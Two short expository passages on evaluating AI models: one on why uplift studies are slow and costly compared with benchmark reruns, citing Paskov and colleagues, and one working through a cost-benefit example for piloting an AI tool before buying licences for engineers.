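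A more serious objection is the time and effort required. Paskov and colleagues note that a rigorous study of long tasks can take months or years, by which time the model and even the question may have changed. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but an uplift study needs new participants. To save some effort, they can repeat only the parts that depend on the model, for example by running saved prompts on the new version and having experts grade the results. This will miss some of the improvement, since people write different prompts for better models. Safety assessors often can't wait for a field trial, so they have to rely on quick best-case tests and revise their conclusions as better evidence arrives.

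How much testing a buyer should do depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose licences for 5,000 engineers cost $2.5 million a year, and there is a 20% chance the tool is useless to them. A pilot that reliably revealed this would save $500,000 on average in the first year, and introducing the tool gradually would avoid delaying the benefits if it works. For a team of ten, the licences would cost $5,000, and keeping a simple log of attempts, failures and minutes spent for a few weeks would make more sense than a trial.
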